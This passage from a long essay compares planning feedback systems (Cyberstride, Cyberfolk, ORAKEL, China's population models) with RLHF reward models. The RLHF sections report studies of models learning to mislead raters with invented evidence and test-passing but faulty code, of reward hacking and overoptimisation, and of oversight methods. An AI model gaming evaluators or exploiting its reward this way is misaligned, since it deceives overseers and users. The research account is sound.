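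Decades later, in his memoirs, Kornai presented the 1965 article as having shown that "perfect" planning could not work. In *Winning a Gamble with Communism*, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2007) doubts that Kornai saw it that way at the time. Skidelsky seems to be right, since Kornai looked forward in his 1965 preface to computers that "pour forth columns of figures for the planners". Similar work by the French economist Edmond Malinvaud had even less effect. According to Andreff (2026), in *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*, his models of decentralised planning did not influence planning in France, the Soviet Union or Eastern Europe.

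How much this counts in Hayek's favour is debatable. The method failed first for lack of computing power, and an ordinary laptop can now solve a linear programme of that size in seconds. But faster computers don't remove the months that people spent agreeing on definitions, collecting figures and finding mistakes, and the model covered only 491 products in an economy that made perhaps a million.

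### A projection in place of a report

Hungarian planners asked industries for some information. By contrast, around 1980 the Chinese government hardly consulted people when it used a mathematical model to help decide how many children they should have.

Song Jian was a control theorist who worked on missiles. At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, he found European work that treated population as a control problem, and he took up the idea with a few colleagues. Their model sorted the population by age, applied a death rate to each age, and added each year's births. Births depended on the number of women of childbearing age and the average number of children each would have. An engineer would see the second number as the control input, a quantity the state could set.

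The team calculated that if women kept having three children each, China would have more than four billion people by 2080. The arithmetic is sound. A population eventually holds steady at about 2.1 children per woman, so with three, each generation is roughly 1.4 times as large as the last. Over a century, or about three and a half generations, one billion people would become about three and a half billion, and China's many young people would have pushed the figure higher. But the assumption that fertility would stay the same for a hundred years was weak, because it had just fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade.

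In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that these projections did much to bring about the one-child policy. Mao's government had suppressed demography, so China had few specialists able to challenge the figures, while the missile scientists had computers and great prestige. At a meeting in Chengdu in December 1979, Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a Party school, argued that a one-child rule would be too hard on peasants, who depended on their children for labour and for support in old age. Song's equations did not include this kind of local knowledge. Liang proposed allowing two children, born late and well apart.

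In *Population, Policy, and Politics* (2013), Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang dispute the scientists' importance. They argue that political leaders were decisive and that the projections served to justify what those leaders wanted. The dates give them considerable support, because senior officials were already pressing for one child per couple in 1979, before the press published Song's figures. Greenhalgh has a stronger case for the narrower claim that the projections helped turn a campaign that still tolerated second children into a near-universal one-child rule in September 1980. On either account, the people who made the decision had little information from villages.

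That information reached them later, through resistance. In 1983 the authorities carried out about twenty million sterilisations, and in 1984 the Party began to relax the rule. Most provinces eventually let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Liang got permission to try his own proposal in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi, where the population then grew more slowly than the country's. One county is weak evidence, but it suggests that the strict rule may have achieved little. Raising the limit later did not work as a way to increase births either. The government allowed all couples two children from 2016, but by 2023 annual births had fallen by about half.

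### When raters cannot judge the work

The Chinese villagers knew things that the model left out. With AI, the system that produces an answer often has more relevant knowledge than the person who rates it. Raters can still report a great deal that nobody else knows, such as what they were trying to do, whether an explanation made sense to them, and whether a reply hurt. A patient, for example, knows best where the pain is but usually can't tell whether the dose is right. If the patient clicks on the better of two answers, we can't tell from the click which kind of judgment they were making.

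RLHF can make this worse, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They showed people answers from models before and after this training and asked them to decide, within three to ten minutes, whether each was correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages of text. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often the models were right and how often they convinced people.

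After training, the models convinced people more often that their answers were correct but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. The models got better at selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers. Some of their programs passed the simple tests evaluators were likely to try but failed on other inputs.

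As with flattery, training had reinforced whatever raters preferred, and a well-defended mistake looks right to a hurried reader. The percentages are now of historical interest, because the models were small even for their time and evaluators with an afternoon for each answer would presumably have caught more mistakes. But the same problem can arise with a model of any size when raters don't have time to fully check whether an answer is correct.

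### Helping people judge

Developers can try to narrow that gap by giving raters an AI assistant. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Raters became more accurate with an assistant, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. Using the AI's rating where it was confident and a person's where it was not also gave better results than relying on either alone.

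Another approach is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. This may make false claims easier to spot, because an opponent points out their weaknesses. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested this on claims about Covid-19, using some judges who held mainstream beliefs and some who were sceptical of them. Debate improved judges' accuracy by about 10 percentage points over advice from a single AI. The gain was 15.2 points for the mainstream judges but only 4.7 for the sceptics, whose initial beliefs were further from the evidence.

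Both experiments used questions that a patient layperson could in principle look up. For work that spans several specialities, even an expert may be able to judge only a part. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama propose a way to use such partial knowledge in *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025). A cardiologist who can't name a patient's illness may still be able to say that it isn't heart disease. Suppose each question has K possible answers, and specialists rule out one wrong answer, chosen at random. If the model's accuracy is A, its answer will coincide with the excluded one in a share q of cases, where

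q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), so A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

With four possible answers and a coincidence rate of 10 per cent, the model is right 70 per cent of the time. The developer can learn this even though no specialist knew any of the correct answers. The method is less precise than using full answers, and in this example it needs nearly four times as many questions to measure accuracy equally well. The specialists must also cover all the possibilities between them, because the method cannot work if the correct answer lies outside all their fields.

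It is uncertain how far such help can extend. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games and measured the gap in strength using Elo, the chess rating scale. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker one, supervision succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other three. The supervisors were models and the tasks were games, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for human raters. But they suggest that the type of task matters a great deal, and that a method that works across a small gap may fail across a large one.

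### Where a proof checker can replace the judge

Some work can be checked without human judgment. In a proof language such as Lean, each step of a proof is written in a form that a small program can check against fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows, regardless of how long or persuasive the proof is or whether any human understands it. The same technique can prove that software meets its specification for every possible input, which ordinary tests cannot do.

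People still have to decide what to prove. Before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. A mistake in the translation would have produced a valid proof of the wrong statement. People can make the same mistake when specifying software. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

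Proof checking thus lets people judge the question instead of the answer, and the question is usually shorter and easier to read. This helps most in mathematics and in software with a precise purpose, but little with medical opinions, where the doubt is mostly about facts that no proof can supply.

### AI and dispersed knowledge

AI may also change how much of Hayek's local knowledge a centre can obtain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) take up his argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Dispersed knowledge used to favour local control because much of it existed only in people's heads and because no central office could have processed it all. AI weakens both reasons. A system that learns from recorded calls, repair notes and machine logs can capture some of what an experienced worker knows, and it can process far more material than any head office staff. Once others can own and copy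 that knowledge, its original holder has less of a claim to make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect that AI could shift control towards the centre and towards larger firms.

This is a better reply to Hayek than Lange's because it addresses how to gather the knowledge, not just how to calculate with it. A model can also read an untidy note about the wrong grade of cotton without anyone first turning it into a number in a table. But it learns from what people have recorded, and people don't record everything they know. A booking system can show that a ship will sail half full, but the captain may not decide whether to wait a day for extra cargo until a shipper telephones with an offer.

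## Turning many readings into a few alerts or one score

Even when people record what they know, nobody at the centre can read thousands of separate figures a day, so the centre has to condense them. Cyberstride reduced the daily figures from Chile's factories to a small number of alerts, and a reward model reduces raters' choices to a single score for each answer. Both lose most of the detail, but someone who receives an alert can find out what has happened, whereas a training algorithm uses the scores to make the model produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

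### Beer's three levels and three ratios

A report that a works made 1,900 tons yesterday means little to anyone who doesn't know the works. Beer, in *Brain of the Firm*, compared such figures with two others, which gave him three levels of achievement:

- Actuality is what the works is doing now.
- Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and constraints, if everyone "really worked at it".
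- Potentiality is what it ought to be doing once its managers have developed its resources and removed constraints, within what people already know to be feasible.

Beer formed three ratios from them. Productivity is actuality divided by capability, latency is capability divided by potentiality, and performance is actuality divided by potentiality, or productivity times latency. Where less is better, as with the number of workers a job requires, he inverted the fraction so that full achievement always equals 1. By that rule, the textile mill with 450 of its 500 workers present would score 0.90 for attendance, although his description of the absenteeism ratio implies 1.11.

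Suppose a plant can make 800,000 tons a year as it stands and could make 1,000,000 if its owners removed a bottleneck. Its latency is then 0.80. If it actually makes 600,000 tons, its productivity is 0.75 and its performance is 0.60. The table shows what happens to the ratios if a new manager changes the plant's capability but not its output.

| | Capability (tons) | Productivity | Latency | Performance |
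|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800,000 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After the manager dismisses skilled staff | 700,000 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| After the manager retrains staff instead | 900,000 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

On productivity alone, the manager who weakened the plant looks better than the one who improved it. Beer thought irresponsible cost-cutters like this were wrecking industry, because ordinary accounts would not show the damage for years. The latency index was meant to show it immediately. But Cyberstride received only the actual figure each day. Capability and potentiality stayed fixed until somebody revised them, so the latency index would not have shown the damage until an engineer measured the plant again.

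Beer expected "severe arguments" about the right values for capability and potentiality, and accepted that the values chosen would be somewhat arbitrary. He thought this did little harm as long as nobody kept changing them, because a fall in productivity from 0.75 to 0.65 would be meaningful even if 0.75 might not mean much by itself.

### From a telex message to an alert

Cyberstride grew out of industrial quality control, in which a worker plots measurements on a chart and investigates any that fall outside the usual range. Beer had run a steelworks on this principle between 1949 and 1953, using desk calculators and hand-drawn charts. For Chile, he hired consultants at Arthur Andersen in London, who began programming in January 1972. Their software processed each figure in four steps.

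1. It checked whether the figure plausibly belonged to its series, using a sample of about sixty values. If a mill with 500 employees reported 4,500 present, someone had probably mistyped.
2. It looked up the stored capability and potentiality and calculated the three ratios, to two digits.
3. It rescaled the ratios. A plant that normally runs at 0.95 has much more room to fall than to rise, which makes its fluctuations lopsided. Rescaling made them more symmetrical, so that standard statistical tests would work.
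4. It compared the result with the recent past to see whether something had changed. If nothing had, the software passed nothing on. Otherwise it produced an alert, which was meant to go first to the plant's own managers.

Beer wanted to delete the data after the last step so that no bureaucracy could grow up around them, but the team kept them for the time being to compare with a government plan. Rounding had already reduced each reading to about a hundred possible values, or less than 7 bits, and the alert reduced it much further. Shalizi repeats the writer Dan Davies's view that the output amounted to either "situation nominal" or a warning that something was wrong at the mill.

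Officials above the plant needed different summaries. Beer's example of what not to send a minister was the daily output of a limestone crusher in Arica. But an average can hide a problem that an official needs to know about. If three mills start at 0.80, and one falls to 0.50 while the other two rise to 0.95, the average is still 0.80. Beer planned to build separate indices for each level of management from weighted combinations of plant figures, and to run Cyberstride on those too. He admitted that the team combined the figures in a "rather rough-and-ready fashion".

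### Telling a blip from a lasting change

The fourth step was the hardest. Beer and the consultants had just agreed on a method when Alan Dunsmuir, who managed the programming, rang Beer late one night about a paper in the latest *Operational Research Quarterly*. Beer stayed up all night reading it, and the next day they replaced their method with the one in the paper.

Ordinary forecasting goes wrong when a trend changes or a single freak reading comes in. Harrison and Stevens, who wrote the paper, developed a method that considers such events explicitly. A new reading may reflect no change, a passing blip, a step to a new level, or a change of slope that will carry the series further each day. The software gives each explanation a probability. When a reading arrives, the software multiplies each probability by how well that explanation predicted the reading, then rescales the results so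 they add up to 100 per cent.

In a simplified, invented example, an index has been steady near 0.80, with an ordinary daily standard deviation of about 0.02. On any day, a blip, a step and a change of slope each have a 1 per cent chance of starting, which leaves a 97 per cent chance that nothing unusual starts. Each of the three typically moves the reading by about 0.10 on the day it starts. Today's reading is 0.70.

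| Explanation | Before the reading | After 0.70 | If the next reading is 0.79 | If it is 0.70 | If it is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 97% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Passing blip | 1% | 33% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Step | 1% | 33% | 0.7% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Change of slope | 1% | 33% | 0% | 7% | 99.8% |

Ordinary variation would produce a reading this far from 0.80 less than once in a million days, so the software can practically rule out "no change". But the three other explanations fit a reading of 0.70 equally well, so no calculation can tell which is right from that reading alone. They differ only in their predictions for the next day, when the reading should return to about 0.80 after a blip, stay near 0.70 after a step, or fall further to about 0.60 if the slope has changed. The last three columns assume that no new disturbance begins on the second day.

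The second reading strongly influences the conclusion, whereas on an ordinary day one more reading near 0.80 would hardly matter. Beer found this feature "especially attractive" because the filter became more sensitive when something seemed to be happening. The method also gave a range of likely future values instead of a single value, so a manager could see how uncertain the forecast was. But waiting for the next reading added a day to any delay in Santiago.

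### False alarms and misses

Any such filter has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Beer planned for tens of thousands of indices a day. Suppose there were 30,000, all steady, and a simple rule that raised an alert whenever a single reading strayed too far from normal. This is how the choice of threshold would work out, assuming ordinary bell-shaped variation:

| Alert when a reading is off by more than | False alarms per day | Chance of catching a fall of three standard deviations on its first day |
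|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | about 1,370 | 84% |
| 3 standard deviations | about 80 | 50% |
| 4 standard deviations | about 2 | 16% |

With the lowest threshold, staff would spend their days telephoning healthy factories and managers would soon stop taking the calls seriously, while the highest would leave most real problems of this size unnoticed for days. The Harrison–Stevens method improves the balance between false alarms and missed problems by using several readings together, but someone still has to decide how much variation is normal for each series and how probable a real change must be before the software raises an alert.

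The right level of confidence for raising an alert depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Statistics can supply the probability of a breakdown, but not how bad the mistakes are. If missing a breakdown is twenty times as bad as making a needless telephone call, it is worth calling as soon as the chance of a breakdown exceeds one in 21, or about 5 per cent. For a plant with a spare machine, the ratio might be two to one, and the manager could wait until the chance reached a third.

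In practice, the team had to tune each series separately. In May 1972, with computer time short, eight series took a week. At that rate, 30,000 would have taken about 72 years. The programmers then wrote software to help with the tuning, and by July a temporary version of Cyberstride was routinely processing thirty indices. Beer estimated ten or a dozen indices per plant, so this was enough for about three plants. The permanent version produced its first printout on 11 November 1972.

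### How a reward model learns from choices

The readings in RLHF are choices between answers, and they contain no quantities at all. To turn them into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give it in this form, where r is an answer's score:

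P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)/β</sup>)

The constant β describes how noisy the choices are. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. With β set to 1, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win 73 per cent of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. These chances depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change them, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

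Training infers the scores from raters' choices. Developers usually take a language model and add an output that produces a single number. They show it two answers, A and B, use its scores to calculate the probability that the rater would choose A, and compare this with the rater's actual choice. If the probability was 73 per cent and the rater chose A, training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the rater chose B, training pushes the scores the other way about 2.7 times as hard, because the prediction was further off. This is a small feedback loop, and each adjustment also changes the scores of similar answers.

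### What a comparison leaves out

The formula bases the gap between two answers' scores on how consistently raters choose one over the other, not on how much they care. Suppose 95 of 100 raters slightly prefer an answer with neat headings. The gap is then ln(95/5), or about 2.9. In another comparison, one answer contains a dangerous dose of a medicine, but only 60 of the 100 raters notice, and the rest split evenly between the two answers. The safe answer wins by 80 to 20, and the gap is ln(80/20), or about 1.4, so neat headings would count about twice as much as a safe dose. The formula also can't distinguish a question on which everyone is unsure from one on which two groups firmly disagree.

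A click doesn't record the rater's reason either, so the reward model may learn to reward anything that preferred answers happen to have in common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A polite answer that admits a mistake often deserves to win, and a model trained only on the result may reward the apology instead of the correction. Asking raters to explain their choices, as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment, preserves some of the reasons, but the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't take them as input, so a developer has to use them in some other way.

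Nor can a comparison register anything that neither answer raises, such as the religious reply that raters never saw.

### When the score rises and quality falls

In training, developers search for the answers the reward model scores highest, so its errors matter more than they would if it were used only to describe answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search continues. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

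They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

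R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers are from those the model would normally give. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance. α describes the early gain, and β (unrelated to the one in the Bradley–Terry formula) describes how fast errors offset it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after testing values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

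More comparisons and larger reward models delayed and reduced the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. The experiment shows that optimisation can turn a useful score into a misleading one. It can't show when human raters would have noticed the decline, because no people judged the answers.

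For quality to fall, some errors in the reward score have to be larger or more systematic than ordinary noise. Suppose the score were the true quality plus independent random error, and both varied equally. An answer that scored 4 points above average would then be, on average, 2 points better than average. Half the apparent gain would be luck, but higher-scoring answers would still tend to be better.

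A hypothetical example shows how few such errors are needed. True quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers perfectly and the remaining one 5 points too high, perhaps because that answer apologizes profusely. A developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers generated | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
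|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

With a hundred answers, the developer usually finds a good one before finding an overrated one, but with 10,000, about ten are overrated and one of them is almost always chosen. The reward model is as accurate as before, but the larger search is more likely to find its mistakes.

### Work on overoptimisation since 2022

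Newer training methods often skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, but they don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for the truth. Correcting for raters' preference for long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

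Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how much more data helps, and Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. In their mathematical model, the most that training can improve the average answer is

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much true quality varies between answers, K is how far the developer lets the model drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a typical request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is 2, no amount of data can bring a gain of more than 2σ. If drift is unlimited and one answer in a hundred is relevant, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 4.2σ, and ten times as many raise this only to 4.7σ. The reason is that comparisons help a developer choose among the answers they cover, and the best of a large group improves very slowly as the group grows. The best of 100 draws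 from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9.

K should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. A developer gives up some improvement by allowing less drift than that, and risks overoptimisation by allowing more. To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a much larger one, with 70 billion parameters. The predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best results for the smallest model, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained almost as much, 99.0 per cent, so the experiment is better evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

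Other researchers have tried to make the score harder to exploit. In one approach, developers train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them rate it highly. If three models score an answer 9, 8 and 2, a cautious developer uses the 2. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes the models share, and models trained on ratings from the same people probably share many. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes related methods that penalise answers where the score is least trustworthy. It lists repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style among the typical symptoms of exploiting the score.

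*IR³* (2026) tries to split a learned reward into a "clean" part and a part that reflects exploitable features. Developers can then train on the clean part alone, or subtract the other part as a penalty. They can also set a limit on exploitation and, like a thermostat, raise the penalty when the model exceeds the limit and lower it when it doesn't. All three approaches depend on a correct split. If *IR³* classed every apology as exploitation, for example, training would teach the model never to admit a mistake.

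*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a method that keeps updating the reward model with information from the language model's internal activity, so that the scoring adapts as the language model changes. It supports this partly by comparing eight overoptimised answers with eight normal ones, which produced visibly different internal patterns. The comparison suggests the idea, but sixteen answers are too few to show how reliable it is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers have to combine methods, because gentler optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable score and a better score can still fail under strong enough optimisation.

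### An alert and a target

A wrong reading in Cyberstride would usually have done little damage. If a clerk mistyped the number of workers present, someone might have phoned the mill, learned of the mistake and gone back to work. The alert contained no remedy. When there was a real problem, as Shalizi notes, managers and officials had to find the solution themselves, such as another supplier. So before anybody acted on the figure, someone had a chance to discover that it was wrong, or that it was right for an unexpected reason.

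In reward-model training, nobody makes that telephone call. The algorithm trains the model to produce more answers like the ones that score high, whether or not the scores are right. An error rate that is acceptable in an alarm can therefore be disastrous when the score is a target. In the invented case above, about one in a thousand answers read at random would be overrated, but a developer who kept the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers would get an overrated one almost every time.

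The difference lies in how people use a number rather than in the statistics behind it. Beer himself wanted managers to raise all three of his indices, and his example of the cost-cutter shows what can happen when a firm judges someone by only one. AI developers could use some human feedback the way Chile meant to use its alerts.

The simplest way is to keep some human judgments out of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to test the finished system against these held-out judgments because a high reward-model score is not enough. If the score rises while people's opinion of the answers falls, the developer knows to stop and investigate. This works only while the judgments stay separate. A developer who tries two hundred versions and picks the one the held-out raters like best for release is also optimising for their ratings, though far less intensively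 than training would. New raters should then check the chosen version.

Complaints from users could serve the same purpose after release. The few people who click thumbs-down are a poor sample, so training on their clicks is risky. But Beer's point about imprecise indices applies here. If the same sorts of people keep clicking, a change in the rate can be informative even when the rate itself isn't. If thumbs-down clicks on medical questions stay near 4 per cent of all ratings for weeks, then jump to 6 per cent after an update, someone should read those conversations. They may find a fault in the update, or only that a news story has brought in different users with harder questions. The rate would still leave out users who never click, just as the data in Santiago left out factories that sent no figures.

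Detectors of exploitation could also work this way, using the internal patterns that accompany overoptimised answers to flag examples for a person to read. But once a detector's output becomes part of the reward, training will favour answers the detector misses, so a developer who uses one detector in training needs another that is kept out of training.

Alerts cannot replace a reward model. A warning that answers have become evasive doesn't provide a better answer, and the developer still has to find the cause and retrain the model, usually against some score. People also have to read whatever the alerts flag. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and flags one in 10,000, its staff have a thousand to read every day.

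## Live approval as a steering signal

Cyberstride's alerts could show officials that a mill had run short of cotton, but not whether people were content with the government. In March 1972, Stafford Beer wrote a paper on how citizens could report this themselves. In the scheme that became known as Cyberfolk, people would turn a dial to show how satisfied they were, and the government and the public would both see the combined reading at once. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a chatbot's answers are similar, since people can press them at any moment without giving a reason. An AI developer can also train the model directly on the clicks.

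### Television without a reply

Beer reasoned from Ashby's law. Citizens produce far more variety than a government can take in. Democracies had dealt with this by grouping people into parties, giving each district a representative, and holding elections several years apart. In the other direction, the government made a few general decisions and a bureaucracy worked out what they meant for each person. Beer thought this system was slow but kept the two sides in balance.

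Beer argued that television had upset the balance. A government could now address the whole country every day, as if it were talking to each viewer at home, and a programme could spend an hour speculating about the consequences of a single sentence. Viewers could still reply only through the old channels. He predicted that pressure would build until it led to demonstrations, and perhaps to violence or revolt, though many countries have had television for decades without a revolt. He presented the prediction as a consequence of Ashby's law, but the law only limits what a regulator can achieve and doesn't predict how people will behave when nobody listens to them.

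Beer thought plebiscites, opinion polls and computerised audience votes would not solve the problem, because somebody else writes the questions. People may seem to support a policy they dislike because of how the pollster worded the choice, and they can't comment on anything the pollster left out. Some people aren't used to analysing issues or putting their views into words. Others may lie because they fear the authorities will identify and punish them.

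He also worried that such a system could become "a giant teaching machine to condition the public". A government that constantly measured people's reactions could adjust its messages until people wanted what it had already decided to give them. Beer conceded that this might have advantages, such as changing eating habits to suit the food supply, but thought the loss of freedom could easily outweigh them. His own design did not remove this danger, because conditioning requires a record of how people react, and a dial that people adjust throughout a speech records their reactions in more detail than any poll.

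### The dial and the public display

Beer's meter had a knob and interleaved coloured segments. Turning the knob changed the proportions of "happy" and "unhappy" on the display, along with the electrical signal the meter sent. People could set it anywhere between total disquiet and total satisfaction. Beer called the quantity eudemony, after Aristotle's term for general well-being. Each person's brain would weigh up things like queues, wages and the minister's speech and compute a single setting.

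A properly chosen sample of citizens would watch television in official meeting places, with about one meter for every three people. A simple circuit would add up the meters' voltages and show the total on a large meter in the television studio, visible to the speakers and the viewers at home. Beer also left a wall of Cybersyn's operations room blank for such a meter. He imagined officials debating there on live television while the needle sank whenever they pursued an unpopular idea.

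Beer planned to start with a factory. Each section would have a meter, with larger ones at the entrance and in the manager's office to show the total. In his example, a team annoyed about missing raw materials turns its meter down, but on the way home its members notice that the factory as a whole is content. They then have to decide whether they overreacted or the managers have won over their colleagues. Beer thought the public display would let workers discuss such questions and keep the manager from pretending not to know how they felt. He worked on the idea with two sociologists from a Chilean research institute, but the government fell before they could run the experiment.

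But the public display can distort the measurement. If the annoyed team turns its meter back up to match everyone else, the total no longer shows what people independently think. Televised election debates later provided a good test of this. In some debates, broadcasters give 20 to 30 undecided voters a handset with a dial and show their average approval as a moving line called "the worm". *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates* reports an experiment in which 150 people watched a live British debate with a worm that the researchers secretly controlled. Most viewers did not notice the manipulation, but it influenced who they thought had won and even how they intended to vote.

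### Fifteen friends and ten meters

Beer's son Simon, an electronic engineer, built the prototype in England. A single wire connected its ten meters to a large one that showed their total. Anyone could turn a dial at any time, so the large meter needed heavy damping to keep the needle from jumping about. Damping has a drawback similar to that of a high alarm threshold in Cyberstride, because it suppresses brief but genuine reactions along with the noise.

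The only trial took place at a lecture to about fifteen friends who all worked on the project. The lecturer reported interest and excitement, but Beer wrote that the group "rapidly learned how to rig the system". They agreed to alternate between positive and negative responses to confuse the lecturer.

This takes very few people when there are only ten meters. Suppose seven stay at 50 per cent while three swing together between 0 and 100. The average then moves between 35 and 65 per cent, and the lecturer might think the whole room had changed its mind. With 10,000 meters, the same three would move the average by only 0.03 percentage points. A party or trade union could still distort the average in a large system by telling thousands of members what to do.

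Beer did not think the rigging discredited the idea. He remarked that if democratic assemblies banned coalitions, the results might well be sterile. His point holds for parties that combine to pass a law, but his friends' readings had nothing to do with the lecture. Beer thought the most positive result was the lecturer's comment that speakers usually keep cool because they have no idea how the audience is reacting. That comment could also count against the system, since a minister who watches the needle may start saying whatever makes it rise.

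This small trial showed only that the circuit worked and that a few people could mislead a speaker by cooperating. No policy was at stake, nobody had a reason to fear the government, and Beer reported no measure of whether the feedback improved the lecture. The trial also doesn't show whether rigging would have been more or less common in real use. Strangers would probably have played fewer tricks than a roomful of friends, but people in the middle of a strike would have had better reasons to cheat.

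For a whole country, Beer worried mainly that people take time to recognise what a policy implies. Suppose a government builds a power station that raises taxes for three years and then makes electricity cheaper. The dials may fall at once, and a government that obeyed them would cancel the project after people had paid some of the extra tax but before anyone got cheaper electricity. Beer recalled Richard Crossman, a former British minister, complaining that he took the blame for his predecessor's foolish decisions and that his successor would get the credit for his own wise ones. Beer could not say whether quick reactions that cause wild swings were better or worse than slow reactions to events long past.

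### ORAKEL

In West Germany, a form of live feedback did reach a television audience. The public broadcaster WDR and its partners showed ORAKEL in 1971 and 1972. The name means "oracle" and stands for "Organised Representative Articulation of Critical Development Gaps". Helmut Krauch, a systems researcher who advised the federal government, was the driving force behind it. In 1967 he had taken part in an experiment at Berkeley, California, in which citizens continuously rated a debate between politicians and experts while a computer displayed the results. Most of what follows comes from *Von Delphi zum ORAKEL* (2019), a history by the media scholar Eva Schauerte.

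The first series was about environmental protection. A representative of industry, a representative of the state, a left-wing poet and a professor of medicine debated in the studio. A group of scientists and a panel of citizens chosen to represent the population could interrupt them. At set times, viewers phoned in their opinions. Students transferred the answers to punched cards, and two analysts explained the results on air.

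Nearly 3,000 calls came in, and some viewers who couldn't get through tried to force their way into the studio. About 80 per cent of the participants thought ORAKEL could determine viewers' opinions, and 95 per cent wanted to take part again. Roughly two-thirds wanted politicians to take its ratings into account. These figures cover only people who had taken part, so they don't show how the wider public felt.

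A second programme, on 30 December 1971, dealt with television itself. It drew more than 6,000 calls on nine questions, but Krauch concluded that viewers had little connection with the subject, so the number of calls was evidently a poor guide to how much people cared. Question captions came up wrong, display boards failed, and ringing telephones drowned out the discussion. The analysts were disappointed to find no differences between the answers of men and women or of people from different social backgrounds. Krauch repeatedly noted that few socially or economically disadvantaged people took part, which may partly explain the lack of differences.

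Unlike Cyberfolk, ORAKEL told politicians what people were judging. But its organisers chose the subjects and the questions, which was Beer's main objection to such systems. Other critics doubted that it would bring government closer to the public. One Austrian political scientist called it smoke and mirrors and thought the computers would make politics even harder to understand.

The broadcasts ended in 1972. In the introduction to a book that includes an English translation of Schauerte's article, Gómez-Venegas (*Frictions*, 2023) mentions government pressure on the programme. Schauerte's article gives clearer evidence that Krauch's research group was in trouble. The group had failed to produce the quick reforms the government wanted, and the head of the Chancellery complained that it interfered too much in matters of content. It lost political support and broke up in the following years,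 with Krauch's department moving to a nuclear research centre. ORAKEL had shown that thousands of people would use such a channel, but it ended too soon to show whether their answers could improve a decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

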